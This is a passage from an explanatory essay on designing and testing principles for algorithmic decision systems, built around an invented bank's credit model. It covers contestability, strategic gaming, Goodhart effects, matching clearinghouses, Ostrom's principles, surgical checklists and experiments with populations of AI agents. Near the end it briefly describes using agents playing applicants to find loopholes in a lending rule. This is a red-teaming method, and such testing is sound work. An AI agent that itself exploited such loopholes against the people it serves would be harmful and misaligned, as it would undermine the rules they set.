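| Törnberg's principles | Rules for agents that judge one another | Numerical limits | Disagreements, successful appeals and corrected errors |

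### Provenance, contestability and legitimacy

None of these lists treats provenance as a core notion, although Jordan attributed the ultrasound error to a provenance problem. Basir mentions provenance as a defence against forged media. Törnberg wants records of which model did which work, so that people can spot shared errors and hold operators to account. Neither use would reveal that the meaning of "open debts" had changed.

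Robustness tests can't replace provenance, even though a new data feed is a distribution shift, because they cover only the changes that somebody thought to include, and nobody had thought of store cards. The safety requirement that analysts recheck the model after any change to a data feed is in effect a provenance rule, and it works without anyone having to guess the fault. The bank can measure provenance as the share of inputs that have a recorded source, a definition and a recent check. Provenance also applies to hospitals, and it lets the data team and the analysts work separately. Its weakness is that an input can have complete paperwork and still be wrong.

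Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) found that most responsible AI frameworks leave it out or treat it as part of transparency or fairness. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines it narrowly as giving someone information she can use to demand that a decision be revoked. Broader definitions cover the whole procedure for getting a human to intervene.

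*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which a person does because she thinks it is wrong, from recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better result. If a bank's letter mentions three open debts, the applicant can seek recourse by paying one off, or contest the decision by showing that two are dormant cards. To measure contestability in this narrow sense, the bank could plant errors in 20 test files, give volunteers the resulting letters, and count how many get the decision reversed.

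That test covers only mistakes under the existing rule. An applicant who thinks the bank should never count dormant cards cannot point to a false record. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study, distinguishes individual challenges from collective ones, in which people turn a personal problem into a public dispute. The bank cannot use the success rate of collective challenges as a score, because some of them should fail.

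Legitimacy is harder still to use in design. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines it as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Abiri proposes that recognised public bodies help set the rules, that people get reasons in a form they find credible, and that they can get an impartial review. The Oversight Board that Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts shows why all three matter. In Abiri's view, a court-like procedure can justify how a company uses its power but cannot explain why the company should have it.

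Since legitimacy in this sense is a belief, the bank could measure it with a survey. But the bank could also raise its score by sending refused applicants friendly letters that give misleading reasons. A designer therefore needs another standard to tell whether the bank has earned people's acceptance.

Better models don't remove the need for legitimacy. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while claimants have no real way to challenge the rule. High reliability can even weaken oversight. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) observes that the better a system performs, the harder people find it to second-guess. Suppose the bank's model makes two mistakes in 2,000 applications and a reviewer overturns 20 decisions. At least 18 of her corrections are wrong, so the managers have a good reason to tell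 her to stop, which would leave nobody checking the model's decisions.

### Conflicts between the notions

A stable, published rule is easier to explain than a secret one but also easier to game. Lenders often prefer secrecy, yet applicants still game their rules. US lenders have to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, but credit records do not show which users of an account are married to its owner. Companies therefore charge people to be added, in name only, as users of a stranger's old, well-kept account. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) cites an estimate that one such account moves 28 percent of "subprime" borrowers and 35 percent of "near-prime" borrowers into a better credit category.

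*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) offers a way to measure the conflict: divide the designer's loss when the rule is public by the loss when it is secret. If publishing the three-debt rule leads 20 defaulters to hide a debt, the bank's loss rises from 195 to 395 units, and the ratio is about 2. With the new feed, if reliable customers responded to publication by closing their dormant cards, the loss would fall from 290 to 195 and the ratio would be 0.67. A ratio below 1 means the bank gains from publishing the rule. The ratio leaves out what applicants gain or lose.

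There is some evidence on how to reduce the loss from publishing a rule. In a Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard people's phone habits are to fake and found that complex patterns were harder to manipulate than simple averages. Their method also lets a lender estimate the most it could lose by publishing a rule before it does so. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* that a designer can gain accuracy by committing to put less weight on data that people can manipulate. Once the data arrive, however, she will be tempted to give them more weight. In a competitive market such as lending, keeping the weight down might therefore require government policy or an agreement among lenders.

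The bank also doesn't have to tell everybody the same things. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a company may cite gaming to hide its own poor choices, and that disclosure should vary with the audience. The bank could tell applicants what counts as a debt, show the regulator its full formula, and publish its error rates, which would be little help to a cheat. Under their proposal, a company that made far more errors of one kind than another would have to disclose more unless it could justify the imbalance. With the new feed, the bank makes 190 wrongful refusals for every 10 bad loans. It could reply that bad loans cost more, but it would have to make that case, and might discover the store cards while doing so.

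Retraining causes a different conflict, because it keeps a model up to date but can break promises. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes a hypothetical applicant who learns that her credit score is 50 points too low. Raising it could take her six months to a year, and by then the lender may have changed its criteria.

Suppose the bank tells 100 refused applicants to get down to two debts, and they do. Meanwhile it retrains its model and finds that 12 percent of such people now default. Approving them all, as promised, would lose 120 units through bad loans. Refusing them all would lose 88 units through wrongful refusals, which is 32 less. But if breaking the promise also wastes effort worth half a unit per applicant, the loss from refusing rises to 138, and the bank should keep the promise. On these figures, the promise is worth keeping until the default rate reaches about 14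 percent.

*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) proposes advice that stays valid for a period the designer chooses, which would replace this calculation with a setting. But if the bank has a fixed number of loans, keeping a promise to one applicant may mean refusing a newcomer with a better score. A long guarantee also gives people more time to game the rule. Steady accuracy is not enough to keep such promises. Medina and Kong, in *Home Credit*, describe a competition in which a lender scored models for predicting default on their weekly accuracy and its trend. A model could do well on both measures and still give the same applicant a different answer the next month.

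Auditing can spoil the measures it relies on. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 good applicants, and the bank wrongly refuses 100 in the first group and 200 in the second. If a regulator limits the gap between the two rates to 5 percentage points, the bank can comply by refusing another 50 good applicants in the first group, which raises wrongful refusals from 300 to 350. A ceiling on each group's rate would prevent this, but the bank might then misreport the rates.

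Lending provides good evidence that banks respond to such incentives. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, and Germany introduced rules under which this share depended on a bank's own estimates of risk. Using records of individual loans, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found in *The limits of model-based regulation* that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. At the invented bank, where 1.2 percent of borrowers default, an error of half a point would miss about two-fifths of the defaults. The journal version (Behn et al., 2022) adds that banks with more to gain underreported risk more.

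This suggests that regulators should attach smaller rewards to figures a bank calculates for itself and compare those figures with later outcomes. Basir's list of safeguards includes random audits, which make it harder to prepare for a particular test. No study cited here shows how large the rewards can be before the figures become useless.

### A short list or a plural one

The best argument for a short list is that every notion on it can have a definite measure and a known relation to the others. A designer might need only the losses, the conditions, and the way people respond. Limits on harm need not be a separate notion, because *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how to translate them into design rules. Its method can maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group, and its tests use real preferences about kidney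 allocation and food distribution. But the method assumes that people's gains are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features.

Adding measures also produces more false alarms. If each measure has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, independently of the others, a sound system will have at least one false alarm in 14 percent of months with three measures and 40 percent with ten. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. Managers can also usually find some measure that makes them look good.

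The case for a plural list is that some values lose their point when a designer adds them up with others. Suppose the bank's appeals service costs it 100 units a month and saves applicants 60. A planner who weighs all gains equally would close it. She could justify keeping it by doubling the weight on applicants' gains, which raises them to 120, but this would change many other decisions too. And if the reason for keeping the service is that the bank owes a hearing to people it refuses, the new weight would misstate that reason.

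A defender of the short list can treat the hearing as a fixed requirement, like a patient's refusal to let a hospital sell her records. But someone must still have the authority to choose the requirements, so the defender still needs a notion of accountability or legitimacy, which no calculation can replace in that role.

Researchers could test part of this disagreement by recording, for 100 lenders, the losses each one causes, how easily customers can contest its decisions, and whether they think it has a right to make them. If losses alone predicted later complaints, court defeats and customer departures as well as all three measures together, the additional notions would add little. If lenders with similar losses had very different results depending on how easily customers could appeal, designers would need contestability as a separate notion. Abiri's account of social media favours the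 plural view, since platforms greatly widened access to an audience while the public increasingly questioned their right to set the rules. But this is one history without a comparison group, and people may have been reacting to harms that a better measure of losses would have counted.

Such a study could show which notions help to predict and prevent trouble. It would not change the mind of someone who believes a refused applicant deserves a hearing even if hearings never alter the result. Törnberg similarly accepts that experiments can test whether AI agents keep to their objectives but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

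## Testing whether principles hold across domains

A study of 100 lenders could show which concepts help people design loan-scoring systems, but not whether the same concepts would help in a hospital or a court. People who say that a concept "works elsewhere" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

People who say that a finding holds across domains may mean that a model fitted to one place's records also predicts well in another. This can easily fail, as it did with Epic's sepsis model, whose accuracy varied widely between hospitals. They may instead mean that a design works elsewhere. A design is an arrangement that others can copy even if they use a different model, such as a rule that the bank's automatic refusals stop after any change to a data feed until analysts have rechecked the model. The most general claim is that a principle predicts which designs will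 work elsewhere. One candidate is that reviewers catch a system's mistakes only if they can see evidence the system did not use. This principle predicts that a loan officer who reads applicants' own papers will find some of the dormant store cards, and that a second doctor who looks at the same blurred scan as the software will add little.

An engineering discipline needs only its principles to hold across domains. Engineers don't expect a bridge designed for one river to fit the next, because they can use the theory of bridges to work out beforehand what each site requires. Models and designs can fail in a new domain without discrediting the discipline, as long as its principles predicted the failure.

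A principle can also partly avoid the portability trap. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may have such different concerns about fairness that a system built for one does not suit the other. The principle about reviewers allows for this because a designer must find out what reviewers in the new setting see before applying it. But the trap can return when one of the principle's terms has no definition in the new setting. A lender can define a mistaken refusal by whether the applicant would have repaid, but a welfare office that may make exceptions for compelling personal circumstances has no such definition. The principle yields no predictions there until someone supplies one.

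### Clearinghouses for new doctors

Economists have tested one principle of this kind thoroughly. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed so hard for new doctors that they hired students two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. The profession ended this early hiring in the early 1950s with a clearinghouse, in which students and hospitals rank each other and a fixed procedure matches them. British regions had the same problem in the 1960s and set up their own clearinghouses, but they chose different procedures because nobody yet knew that the choice mattered.

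The economist Alvin Roth, who later led the redesign of the American clearinghouse, argued that a clearinghouse needs to produce stable matches. A match is stable if everyone finds their partner acceptable and no student and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Such a pair would have a reason to make their own deal. Suppose three students and three hospitals with one job each submit these lists.

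| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North hospital | Ben | Ann | Cal |
| South hospital | Ben | Ann | Cal |
| West hospital | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| Ann | South | North | West |
| Ben | South | North | West |
| Cal | North | West | South |

Newcastle multiplied the ranks that the two sides of each possible pair gave each other, and made the matches with the lowest products first. South and Ben rank each other first, so their product is 1 and they match. Of the remaining pairs, North and Cal have a product of 3 × 1 = 3, West and Ann also have a product of 3, and North and Ann have a product of 2 × 2 = 4. So Newcastle matches North with Cal and West with Ann. But North prefers Ann to Cal, and Ann prefers North to West, so the matching is unstable.

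From 1969, Edinburgh used a version of a procedure called deferred acceptance. North and South both make an offer to Ben, and West makes one to Ann. Ben keeps South's offer and rejects North's. North then makes an offer to Ann, who drops West for North. West makes its next offer to Cal, who accepts. Cal would prefer North, but North prefers Ann, so no pair has a reason to make a separate deal.

*The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) lists 16 clearinghouse schemes, one of which covers about 30 medical specialties. All nine with stable procedures were still in use, except for a branch for lawyers in British Columbia. Of the seven with unstable procedures, five had failed. By the time Newcastle gave up its scheme in 1981, 80 percent of the lists that students and hospitals submitted named only one choice, which had also ranked them first, evidently because the two sides had arranged the match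 beforehand.

Hindsight could have had little influence on this comparison, because anyone can calculate from a procedure's rules whether it is stable. But Newcastle and Edinburgh also differed in other ways, one of which might have mattered more. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, Kagel and Roth (2000) therefore compared the two procedures in a laboratory and kept everything else the same.

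In each session, six people played firms and six played workers. Half of each group were "high productivity", and a match with one of them was worth about $15, compared with about $5 for anyone else. Each firm could make one offer in each of three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the last. Players first went through ten markets without a clearinghouse and learned to match early, because anyone who waited might end up with nobody. In the next 15 markets, a clearinghouse paired everyone who was still unmatched in the last period. Three sessions used Newcastle's procedure and three used Edinburgh's.

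Just before the clearinghouse was introduced, early matching cost the players in each market a combined average of $7.74. At first, both procedures reduced this cost by about the same amount. By the last five markets, it was $6.14 with Newcastle's procedure and $1.74 with Edinburgh's. The experiment also showed how the change happened, which nobody had been able to observe in the real markets. Most players still tried to match early. Some failed, ended up in the clearinghouse by accident, and learned from the result whether it was worth waiting for.

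In other sessions, Kagel and Roth reduced the value of a match between two high-productivity players by $5, so those players lost less from a bad match. Early matching fell sharply under both procedures, and the difference between them largely disappeared. Stability therefore matters most when a bad match is much worse than matching early. With so few sessions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the effect agrees with theory and with the British record.

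The two unstable schemes that survived, in Cambridge and at the London Hospital, could count against the idea that unstable schemes fail. Roth points out that they were the smallest markets and that each involved a single medical school and its own teaching hospitals. The economist Utku Ünver ran a follow-up experiment to test whether this explanation was just a convenient excuse. In otherwise identical laboratory markets, the procedure from those two places did no better than Newcastle's, which suggests that it had survived because of the markets' special features. Stability does not guarantee survival. According to Kagel and Roth, law firms in Vancouver and the American specialty of periodontics both left stable clearinghouses in the 1990s.

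The American clearinghouse also shows that a principle can remain useful after a design has to be replaced. By the 1990s, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year belonged to couples who wanted two jobs in the same city. Under an early rule, the clearinghouse placed one "leading member" and then looked for a job nearby for the other. Many couples ignored the clearinghouse and dealt with hospitals directly, as the principle would predict, since the rule did not let them state which pairs of jobs they wanted. When a new rule allowed them to rank pairs of jobs, they came back. A stable match always exists in the simple model, but may not exist when couples take part. Roth's group had to develop a new procedure, but they still knew it should aim for stability.

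### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Stability is easier to check than most principles for institutions, which are more like those of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied communities that share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system, and in 1990 she proposed eight design principles to explain why some of them sustain their resource for generations while others exhaust it. For example, clear rules should define who may use the resource, and the people who watch for rule-breaking should answer to the users.

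*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73, and the averages for forests, fisheries and irrigation were all between 3.67 and 3.92. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence.

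They also coded 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many case reports did not mention every principle, so the totals below differ.

| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who monitor the rules answer to the users | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
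| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Local bodies belong to larger ones | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 |

The principle about monitors has 35 cases in its favour and 3 against. The principle about larger bodies has 34 in favour and 17 against, and 13 communities failed even though they followed it.

These are associations, and the cause can run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 forests in India in which those with guards were in worse condition. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards when their forest is already in trouble. Similarly, in a survey of banks, those with the most reviewers might make the most wrongful refusals because regulators had ordered the worst banks to hire more.

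The coding also depends on judgement. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases using a stricter definition of success that excluded communities with serious conflict. Their coding differed from the original often enough that they called for better guidelines, and they had full information on only 27 cases. The overall pattern still held. Successful communities followed an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles and sub-principles, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones.

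But the importance of a principle depended on the resource. Clear membership rules mattered for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as forests. The only two principles that were important everywhere were that rules should suit local conditions and that people should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. The first is hard to test, because someone who knows that a fishery collapsed can nearly always find some way its rules did not suit it. To make predictions from this principle, researchers would need to define a good fit before they learn how the community fared.

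Experiments can separate cause from effect here, as they did for clearinghouses. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes one in which university students play a simulated foraging game and only some groups receive guidance based on Ostrom's principles. The field evidence so far supports the principles well as a description of communities that share natural resources, but it does not test them on hospitals or banks.

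### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed the checklist from pilots, who have used checklists since the 1930s. The surgical checklist is a rare case where people carried a design from one domain to another and then measured its effects. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which include confirming the patient's identity and the operation the team is about to perform.

Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent, and *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47 percent. These results led the UK and Canada to make checklists compulsory.

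David Urbach and colleagues (2014) then examined 101 hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered 109,341 patients in the first period and more than 106,000 in the second. After adjustment for differences between patients, complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent and deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

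The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect like the earlier one. If complications had fallen by 36 percent, as they did in the eight hospitals, Ontario's rate would have dropped to about 2.5 percent. The study's margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 10 percent.

One likely explanation is that hospitals used the checklist differently. In the eight hospitals, local researchers introduced it to the staff and followed the results. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it, which encourages staff to tick the boxes whether or not they stop and talk. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* observed operations directly and found that teams often did not complete the checklist properly, and that this varied by surgical specialty. If proper use cuts complications by 36 percent and merely ticking the boxes does nothing, Ontario's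 result is consistent with proper use in up to about 28 percent of operations.

The other likely explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because they knew researchers were watching. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but there was no significant change in six other specialties. Even if a checklist had no effect, seven independent comparisons would have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

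Both explanations are probably partly right, and the two studies cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning hospitals to receive the checklist alone or with training, and having observers record what the teams do.

The same difficulty would arise at the bank. Its managers could require a checklist for every change to a data feed, with the question "Does 'open debts' mean the same thing in both systems?" An engineer who called the supplier to ask would probably discover the store cards, but one in a hurry could tick the box without asking, and the record would look the same in both cases.

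### Which differences to measure

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out when a causal result from one place applies in another, a property they call transportability. A causal result describes what happens when somebody changes something, such as what a reviewer sees. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what, mark where the two places may differ, and use the mathematics of such diagrams to determine whether the result applies in the second place and what they need to measure first.

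Suppose the bank runs a randomised trial in which some reviewers see applicants' original documents along with the score. The documents help reviewers catch another 40 percent of the wrongful refusals when they have enough time, and another 10 percent when they are rushed. Reviewers have enough time for 80 percent of cases, so the average gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 percentage points.

A welfare office is considering the same change, but its reviewers have enough time for only 20 percent of their cases. It should expect a gain of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 points. In general, if *z* stands for the circumstances that alter the effect,

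effect in the new place = Σ (effect in the trial for circumstances *z*) × (share of *z* in the new place),

where the sum covers every value of *z*. The welfare office has to measure how often its reviewers are rushed. It doesn't have to measure the many other ways in which its claimants differ from borrowers, such as their age or where they live, if those differences do not alter the effect of showing the documents.

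Measuring the wrong variable can be worse than measuring nothing. Suppose only senior reviewers at the bank have enough time, and the welfare office calls 90 percent of its reviewers "senior" although most of them are rushed. An analyst who used job titles in the formula instead of available time would predict a gain of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37 points, more than twice the true figure.

Some differences rule out any such calculation. If the welfare office's documents come from the same faulty database as its scores, reading them will not reveal the errors, however much time reviewers have. The effect is then different from the effect at the bank, and the bank's trial contains no information about it, so the office would need its own trial. It would also need one if its reviewers worked under conditions that never arose at the bank, such as a legal duty to follow the score.

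This partly answers an objection from Selbst and colleagues. They point out that the usual technical methods for moving a model between settings leave out too much, because they represent social context only as a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. A causal diagram can also represent who has the authority to overrule a score or why reviewers are short of time. But somebody has to know enough about both places to draw it, and no calculation will reveal a difference that everyone has overlooked. The method also assumes that the outcome means the same thing in both places. A bank and a court can both count "wrongful refusals", but being wrongly denied a loan is a different harm from being wrongly kept in jail.

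### A test for AI systems

These precedents suggest how to test a principle for AI systems. Researchers would first write down the principle and the conditions it depends on. Suppose they have studied lending and concluded that showing reviewers the original documents prevents wrongful decisions if the documents contain evidence reviewers don't already have, and if reviewers have time to read them and the authority to overrule the system.

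They would then choose domains they had not used to form the principle, check whether the conditions hold there, and register a prediction for each with an independent body before collecting results. The table gives six invented examples. "Falls" means wrongful decisions fall by at least a quarter when reviewers see the documents.

| Domain | Reviewers' situation | Registered prediction |
|---|---|---|
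| Hiring | They have time and authority but see only a ranking | Falls |
| Insurance claims | They have time and authority but see only a fraud score | Falls |
| College admissions | They have time and authority but see only a predicted grade | Falls |
| Hospital alerts | They have less than a minute for each alert | Does not fall |
| Welfare benefits | They have time but may not overrule the system | Does not fall |
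| Pretrial release | They have already heard the same evidence from lawyers | Does not fall |

In each domain, researchers would vary one feature, as Kagel and Roth did. Reviewers would see the documents for a random half of the cases, with the same software, staff and deadlines for both halves. The researchers would count outcomes for people, such as how many qualified applicants are turned down or how many patients miss a treatment they need. The override rate would be easier to measure, but it does not separate corrections from new mistakes.

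A test of whether a principle holds across domains should hold out whole domains. If a researcher pools 60,000 decisions from six domains and sets aside a random tenth for testing, the test set will contain decisions from the same six domains as the rest of the data. A good result would show that the principle describes those six domains, but not that it would hold in a seventh. The test also needs several institutions from each domain, because one hospital may be as unusual as the London Hospital was among the British clearinghouses.

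If someone with no knowledge has an even chance of being right about each domain, they would get all six right with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6 percent. There are six ways to get exactly five right, so the probability of five or more is 7/64, or 11 percent. Six correct predictions would be fairly strong evidence, and five would be much weaker. Researchers should state beforehand which result they will count as a pass.

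Assuming that each prediction has an even chance of being right by luck may give the principle too much credit. If showing people more documents helps in 80 percent of all institutions, someone who always predicts an improvement has a 26 percent chance of being right about all of six randomly chosen institutions. For this reason, the table includes three domains where the principle predicts that the change will not help. The results in those domains would show whether the principle is more accurate than always predicting an improvement.

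The six results also need to be independent. If all six institutions buy their software from the same company, one quirk of that software could make several predictions come true together. With only three independent results, the chance of getting all six predictions right by luck would be 1/8.

A true principle can also fail the test. If each of the six studies is so small that it has only an 80 percent chance of reaching the right answer, a true principle has a 26 percent chance of passing all six and a 66 percent chance of passing at least five. If each study has a 95 percent chance, these figures rise to 74 and 97 percent. Researchers who run six small studies could therefore discard a useful principle, so it may be better to run larger studies and accept a principle that fails one of them.

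When a prediction fails, researchers will want to add a condition to the principle, for example that documents help only where reviewers do not fear complaints. Principles improve this way, but the revised version has to be tested in new domains because it was written to fit the old results. Ünver's experiment on the British schemes that were exceptions is a good model because it tested the explanation for the exceptions separately.

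The whole programme would be slow and expensive. Some institutions would have to approve cases they would normally refuse to learn which refusals were wrong, and a court may be unwilling to release defendants for this purpose. An independent panel could instead decide a sample of cases again with all the evidence, although it would sometimes be wrong too.

### The evidence so far

None of the work examined here shows that a principle for AI systems has passed a test like this. The study by Rabanser and colleagues comes closest, because it varies one condition at a time. But it covers only two benchmarks and measures whether agents complete tasks, not what happens to customers or patients.

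Rabanser and colleagues draw their four dimensions of reliability from the standards of several industries, but agreement among industries on what to measure doesn't show that the measurements predict harm in a new domain. Registered predictions are valuable because, as one of their results shows, a plausible guess about how agents behave can be wrong even within a single benchmark. Consistency typically rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, whereas they point out that one might expect agents to be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, because agents would usually pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones.

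They also suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it lets an agent leave a trial and start real work. To test this proposal, researchers could predict that, in each of several held-out domains, agents that meet the minimums will cause fewer wrongful decisions than equally accurate agents that don't. If the prediction fails, the requirement does not help prevent wrongful decisions in those domains.

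Research on institutions has the opposite weakness. Reinmund and colleagues spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation introduce a tool to prevent falls among older people, then reviewed 22 long-running studies of similar tools and held workshops with 15 practitioners. Their list of 11 problems includes effects on people's work, but all their evidence comes from health care and social welfare, and they used the same evidence to develop and refine the list.

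Some entries are already close to predictions. One is that staff will rely less on a tool when they notice it ignores something they can see for themselves. A bank could test this by telling a random half of its loan officers that the model has no information about a local factory closure, then comparing how often the two groups overrule it. The result would be the first evidence on whether that entry also applies to lending.

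### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Experiments on human institutions are slow partly because no two hospitals are alike. Törnberg proposes to avoid this problem by using AI agents. A researcher can create many populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. In Törnberg's main example, the agents do scientific research. Agents in some populations would have to review other agents' papers before publishing their own, while in other populations reviewing would be voluntary. The researcher could plant errors in some papers and count how many errors each population finds. She could also vary two rules at once to learn whether one weakens the other.

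Törnberg has not yet reported results from such an experiment, and attaches an open question to each principle instead of a prediction. For example, Törnberg asks when compulsory reviewing improves evaluation and when it only leads agents to write perfunctory reviews. To register a prediction, a researcher would have to make a more specific claim, such as that compulsory reviewing will find more errors only if somebody also grades the reviews.

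Suppose a researcher applies this to the bank's agents. She creates 40 populations of 50 agents and plants 100 false debt counts in the files of each population. Agents in half the populations must check one file for every file they submit, while checking is voluntary in the rest. The populations with compulsory checking find 70 of the errors on average and the others find 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The difference is 10, with a margin of error of about 6. She has to calculate that margin from the 20 populations in each group, not the 1,000 agents, because agents in the same population influence one another. If all the agents run on the same model, she has tested the rule on only one kind of agent. She should hold out other companies' models for testing, just as she would hold out domains.

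Such experiments provide direct evidence about institutions made up of AI agents, and that evidence could soon be the best available about any institution. It is less clear what we can learn from them about institutions made up of people. Roth describes a similar experiment with much simpler software, in which Ünver repeated the laboratory comparison of clearinghouses with genetic algorithms (programs that improve their strategies by trial and error) in place of human players. The main results were the same, but when the programs had many strategies to choose from, they appeared to learn to exploit the unstable procedures more thoroughly than people did.

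The programs therefore gave a good indication of what each procedure rewards, but a poorer one of what people will do. A language model is likely to be more like a person in some ways, because it is trained on what people write. But its training data may also include descriptions of Roth's clearinghouses, so if its agents avoid the unstable one, they may be repeating a published result instead of responding to the rules. Researchers could check for this by having agents predict the results of unpublished experiments.

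Even agents that passed this check would have nothing of their own at stake. They don't need a loan to repair a car, lose a career when a match goes wrong, or resent a refusal letter that gives no reason. Experiments with agents therefore provide little evidence about whether people will accept an institution's decisions.

The bank could still use agents to look for faults in a rule before applying it to customers. Suppose it plans to publish its three-debt rule and has 1,000 agents play applicants who want a loan by any means. If some of them discover that they can move a debt into a relative's name for a week, the bank has found a loophole in an evening and at little cost. This test would not show how many real applicants would use the loophole, because that depends on what they know, whom they can ask and how they feel about cheating. To estimate that number, the bank would need a trial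 with people, like the one in Kenya that paid participants to fool a phone app.
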